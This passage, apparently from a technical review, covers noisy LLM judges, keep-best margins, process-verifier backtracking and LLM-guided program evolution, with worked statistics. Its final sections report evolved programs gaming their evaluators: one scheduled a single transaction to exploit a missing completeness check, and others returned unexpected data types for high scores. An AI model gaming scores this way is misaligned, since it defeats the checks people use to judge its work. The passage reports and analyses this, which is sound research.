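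The rule failed badly with Llama 3 8B. The judge's true false-reject rate was 0.61, but the fitted estimate was 0.08. When a draft gets three acceptances in eight votes, the true rates leave P at 80%, because the votes carry almost no information. With the bad estimate, each rejection looks like strong evidence of an error, so P falls to 0.2% and the loop sends the draft to a reviser that breaks 94% of correct drafts. The estimate was 0.27 with 120 drafts and got worse with 300. When J is close to zero, the two groups of drafts have nearly the same acceptance rate, and the fitting method can't separate them.

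Wu and colleagues recommend a separate check on labelled drafts before relying on the rule. If the judge accepts correct and wrong drafts about equally often, they would use a more cautious method that needs no estimated rates.

### Keeping the best draft

If the score is exact, a keep-best rule ensures that the scored property never gets worse from one iteration to the next, because a new draft replaces the old one only if it scores better. With a pass/fail checker, the rule amounts to stopping at the first pass. The rule is more useful when the score has many levels, as with the running time of a program or the length of a delivery route.

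With a noisy judge, every new draft is another chance for a wrong one to get a lucky score. Wu and colleagues guard against this with a margin. A new draft replaces the old one only if it gets at least δ more acceptances out of M votes. If the old draft is correct and the new one is wrong, the probability of a replacement is at most

exp(−(MJ + δ)² / 2M)

provided that the votes are independent and J isn't negative. For M = 8 and J = 0.46, the bound is 43% with no margin and 0.9% with a margin of five votes. The exact probability with the margin is far lower, at about six in a million.

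The margin matters most when the judge is nearly useless. With the Llama 3 8B judge, a wrong draft gets at least one more vote than a correct one 35% of the time, but at least five more only 0.6% of the time. In the test, keep-best scored 79.3% with a five-vote margin and about 34% without one, while the miscalibrated stopping rule scored 22.3%. Submitting the first draft would have scored 80.3%, so the margin prevented most of the accuracy loss from revising but did not improve on the model's unaided accuracy.

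A margin as large as five also blocks good revisions. With eight votes, a draft that has four or more acceptances can never be replaced, since a new draft would need at least nine. In the test with unaltered problems, about half of the wrong first drafts would get at least four acceptances, which helps explain why keep-best gained only 7 points there while forced revision gained 13.5. Wu and colleagues chose this margin after trying every value from zero to eight on the same seven settings they report, so the results may slightly overstate its benefit.

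### How strict the judge should be

The best threshold for accepting a draft depends on how many attempts the system can make, as Iyengar showed for a coding agent. With a single attempt, a filter is worthwhile only if a wrong patch does more harm than no patch.

With more attempts, a strict judge can afford to reject some good work. Suppose 32.5% of patches are correct. A lenient threshold has f = 0.6 and r = 0.05, and a strict one has f = 0.15 and r = 0.4. If every task is equally hard and the system hands in a patch chosen at random from those that pass, the success rates are:

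| Attempts | No filter | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 30.9% | 19.5% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 39.7% | 33.2% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 43.0% | 49.7% |
| 16 | 32.5% | 43.3% | 65.6% |

These rates are invented, but the best choice changes with the number of attempts in the same way as in Iyengar's results. He also tried choosing the threshold from a small set of labelled tasks. Averaged over budgets from 1 to 16 attempts, the chosen threshold scored within 0.33 points of the best threshold for each budget, while always using 0.5 scored 2.6 points below the best and never filtering scored 3.6 below. The method had to account for the judge being more lenient on easy tasks. A version that assumed the same error rates on every task chose too strict a threshold at 16 attempts and lost 2.4 points on average.

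A threshold may not be necessary. With two or more attempts, submitting the patch with the highest score beat every threshold that Iyengar tried. But this method always submits a patch, however low its score, and it depends on the judge's highest scores being reliable.

The number of attempts can also vary by task. When a system picks at random among accepted answers, more samples can't improve its expected accuracy on a task once one has passed. In simulations based on measured error rates for competition programming, stopping at the first accepted answer used 5–25% fewer samples with about the same success rate. Using the saved samples on unsolved tasks raised success by only about half a percentage point, because no model solved most of those tasks.

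### A judge to rank and a checker to accept

If a checker is available, the safest use of a judge is to choose which draft to check next. A bad choice wastes time, but it can't get a wrong draft accepted. Using a judge to explain a failure to the reviser is safe for the same reason. Its advice may make the next draft worse, but the checker will still reject that draft if it is wrong.

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, measured how much ranking can add when many problems share a budget. After k failed attempts at a problem with pass rate p, the next attempt succeeds for the first time with probability

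p(1 − p)^k

as seen from the start. This is highest at p = 1/(k + 1). With 15 attempts already planned, a sixteenth adds about 2.4 percentage points on a problem with a pass rate of 1 in 16, but only 0.1 points on one with a pass rate of 1 in 1,000. Giving the hardest problems the most attempts can therefore waste much of the budget.

Bae replayed stored answers to 128 maths problems from Pythia 1.4B, a small, weak model, with an average of 16 attempts per problem. A checker removed each problem once it was solved. Trying the remaining ones in turn solved 14% of the problems. Thompson sampling, using a related model's past pass rates on the same problems, solved about 27%. This method draws a plausible pass rate for each problem from the current evidence and tries the problem with the highest draw.

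The gain depended on a checker that rarely accepts wrong answers. It persisted at a false-reject rate of 20%, because rejecting a correct answer only leads to another attempt. It fell by about 40% at a false-accept rate of 2%, and almost disappeared at 5%. At 5%, if the model can't solve a problem, the checker still has a 56% chance of accepting a wrong answer within 16 attempts, and the problem then leaves the pool with that answer.

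The large gain also depended on a good ranking of the problems by difficulty. When Gemini and Claude judged difficulty from the text alone, the gain was at most 1.7 points for the weakest models. Their judgements matched what strong models find hard much better than they matched what Pythia gets wrong. On easier sets of problems, an imperfect ranking sometimes lowered the score by withholding attempts from the few problems that still needed them. So the large gain applies mainly to problems that developers run repeatedly, such as benchmarks and training tasks, where past results are available.

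A judge can also check what an exact checker can't, such as whether a program does what the user meant. A draft then has to pass both. Suppose 20% of drafts are correct, and tests accept all of these and 10% of the wrong ones. The precision ceiling is 71%. If a judge then reviews the drafts that passed, and accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, the ceiling rises to 87%. But the system accepts a fifth fewer correct drafts, so it needs more attempts. The 30% has to be measured on wrong drafts that passed the tests, since their mistakes are usually harder to spot than those in an ordinary wrong draft.

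### Going back a step

Some systems use a judge before the draft is complete. A process verifier scores a partial draft by estimating how likely it is to lead to a good result. The simplest way to use it is to weight each possible next step by the model's own probability times the verifier's score, choose one and never go back.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small errors build up under this method. Suppose a model picks each letter at random from *a*, *b* and *c*, and the user wants a string without *c*. If the verifier scores strings slightly too high whenever they end in *a*, every step favours *a*. With a 10% error, each letter is an *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is hard to notice in a string of 100 letters, but a string of 10,000 will have about 238 extra *a*'s on average, which is nearly five standard deviations.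 All the strings are valid, but they aren't the random sample the user wanted.

A verifier can also detect a mistake one step too late. Its score then doesn't help choose the next step, but it would still be useful if the system could undo the previous one.

Their method, VGB, allows this. From any partial draft, it can add a step or remove the last one. The weight for adding a step is the model's probability for that step times the verifier's score for the result. The weight for going back is the verifier's score for the current draft. If the scores are exact, the forward weights add up to the backward weight, so a move from the middle of a draft goes either way with equal probability. Suppose instead that the verifier gave the current draft 0.4, but every way of continuing it scores only 0.1. The forward weights then add up to 0.1, so VGB removes the overrated draft's last step with probability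 0.4/0.5 = 80%.

If a learned judge's scores for partial drafts are always within a constant factor of the truth, and an exact checker scores the finished drafts, the finished drafts converge to the correct distribution. Errors in the judge's scores slow the process down but don't bias the result, so here too the judge can safely guide the search. Without the exact final check, the method can't guarantee the correct distribution, though the errors still don't build up with length in the same way.

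This takes longer because the number of moves grows at least with H² for a draft of H steps, so 100 steps could take on the order of 10,000 moves instead of 100. When good drafts are rare, that is still far less work than writing complete drafts and checking them only at the end. In the letter example, a random string of 32 letters avoids c about once in 430,000 tries.

The experiments were small. Rohatgi and colleagues had a model with half a billion parameters write 32-token passages without the letter e, and GPT-4o-mini judged the passages from VGB more coherent than those from the forward-only method. When the model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB came closer to the correct spread of lengths but did no better on the types of object or the number of distinct tests. To save time, the implementation stopped at the first complete draft, a shortcut the main proof doesn't cover.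 These results support the theory, but they don't show whether backtracking would help a strong model with a long proof or program.

### Program search with a computed score

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs, has a language model modify some of the better ones, and scores the results with ordinary code that the user usually supplies (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The model can't change the scoring code. A bad proposal wastes one evaluation, but the best program so far stays in the population.

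*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs. The system picks a parent program from its archive, shows it to the model with a few related programs, and asks for a change to the code. It runs the new program through a quick test and, if it passes, a fuller one. The archive is divided into cells for different kinds of program, and the keep-best rule applies within each cell, so a new program enters only if it beats the current occupant of its cell. A promising but unusual program can therefore survive alongside the overall leader. In one long run, about 12% of candidates passed the quick test, and the paper estimates that this screening cut computation by a factor of eight. The estimate doesn't account for any good programs the quick test rejected.

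The approach suits problems where the output alone is enough to establish its quality. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) looks for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. A program can count the ones and check for the patterns exactly, so any valid grid with more ones than the previous record is an improvement, regardless of how the model found it.

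It is less clear how much the evolutionary search contributes. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that much simpler methods did about as well in several domains, and warns that some reported gains may come from knowledge researchers built into the setup. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for $28, using a single Python script that keeps one champion program and makes one model call per round. Both results suggest that the exact score and a capable model account for most of the gains.

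New information can help more than further revision, as retrieved lemmas did in Lean. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), the best circle-packing program scored 2.735 when the model relied on its own knowledge and 2.981 when the system also did research between rounds. On a molecular prediction task, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.797 without research and to 0.815 with it. Improvements often came in sudden jumps, so a rule that stopped the search after one round without improvement could easily have missed them.

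Deciding when to stop is harder still because separate runs differ so much. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) ran three search methods on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 rounds for each combination. On a task about planning cheap data transfers, one of them, EvoX, had the lowest expected score from a single run and the highest from the best of 40. On a scheduling task for model servers, EvoX reached its best score with runs of only 60 rounds, but its score with one full run was already within 0.01% of its score with 40. The data-transfer result is therefore better evidence for spending part of the budget on fresh starts. It is also evidence against ranking methods by a single run.

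An evaluator that computes a score can still omit a necessary check. Another of their tasks was to schedule 100 database transactions so that they finish as early as possible. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all of them appeared. The best program from one method scheduled only one transaction and scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. Only 2 of that method's 40 runs found this exploit, so someone would have had a 5% chance of seeing it in one run and a 44% chance in ten. Keep-best makes the problem worse, because a program that exploits the evaluator immediately becomes the version that later programs must outscore.

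Users of AlphaEvolve have met the same problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes programs that got high scores by returning a type of data the evaluator didn't expect. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), mathematicians wanted a measure of progress through a geometric procedure. Some early programs counted the objects created so far, which measures how long the procedure has been running rather than whether it is getting closer to its goal.

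Random noise in the score causes a milder version of this, because the top score is partly due to luck. Among 100 equally good programs with normally distributed noise, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high on average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The evolved probes improved less on the final test than they had during the search. The researchers reduced the noise by training each probe several times with different random seeds. Averaging four runs halves the noise, but each evaluation then takes four times as much compute.
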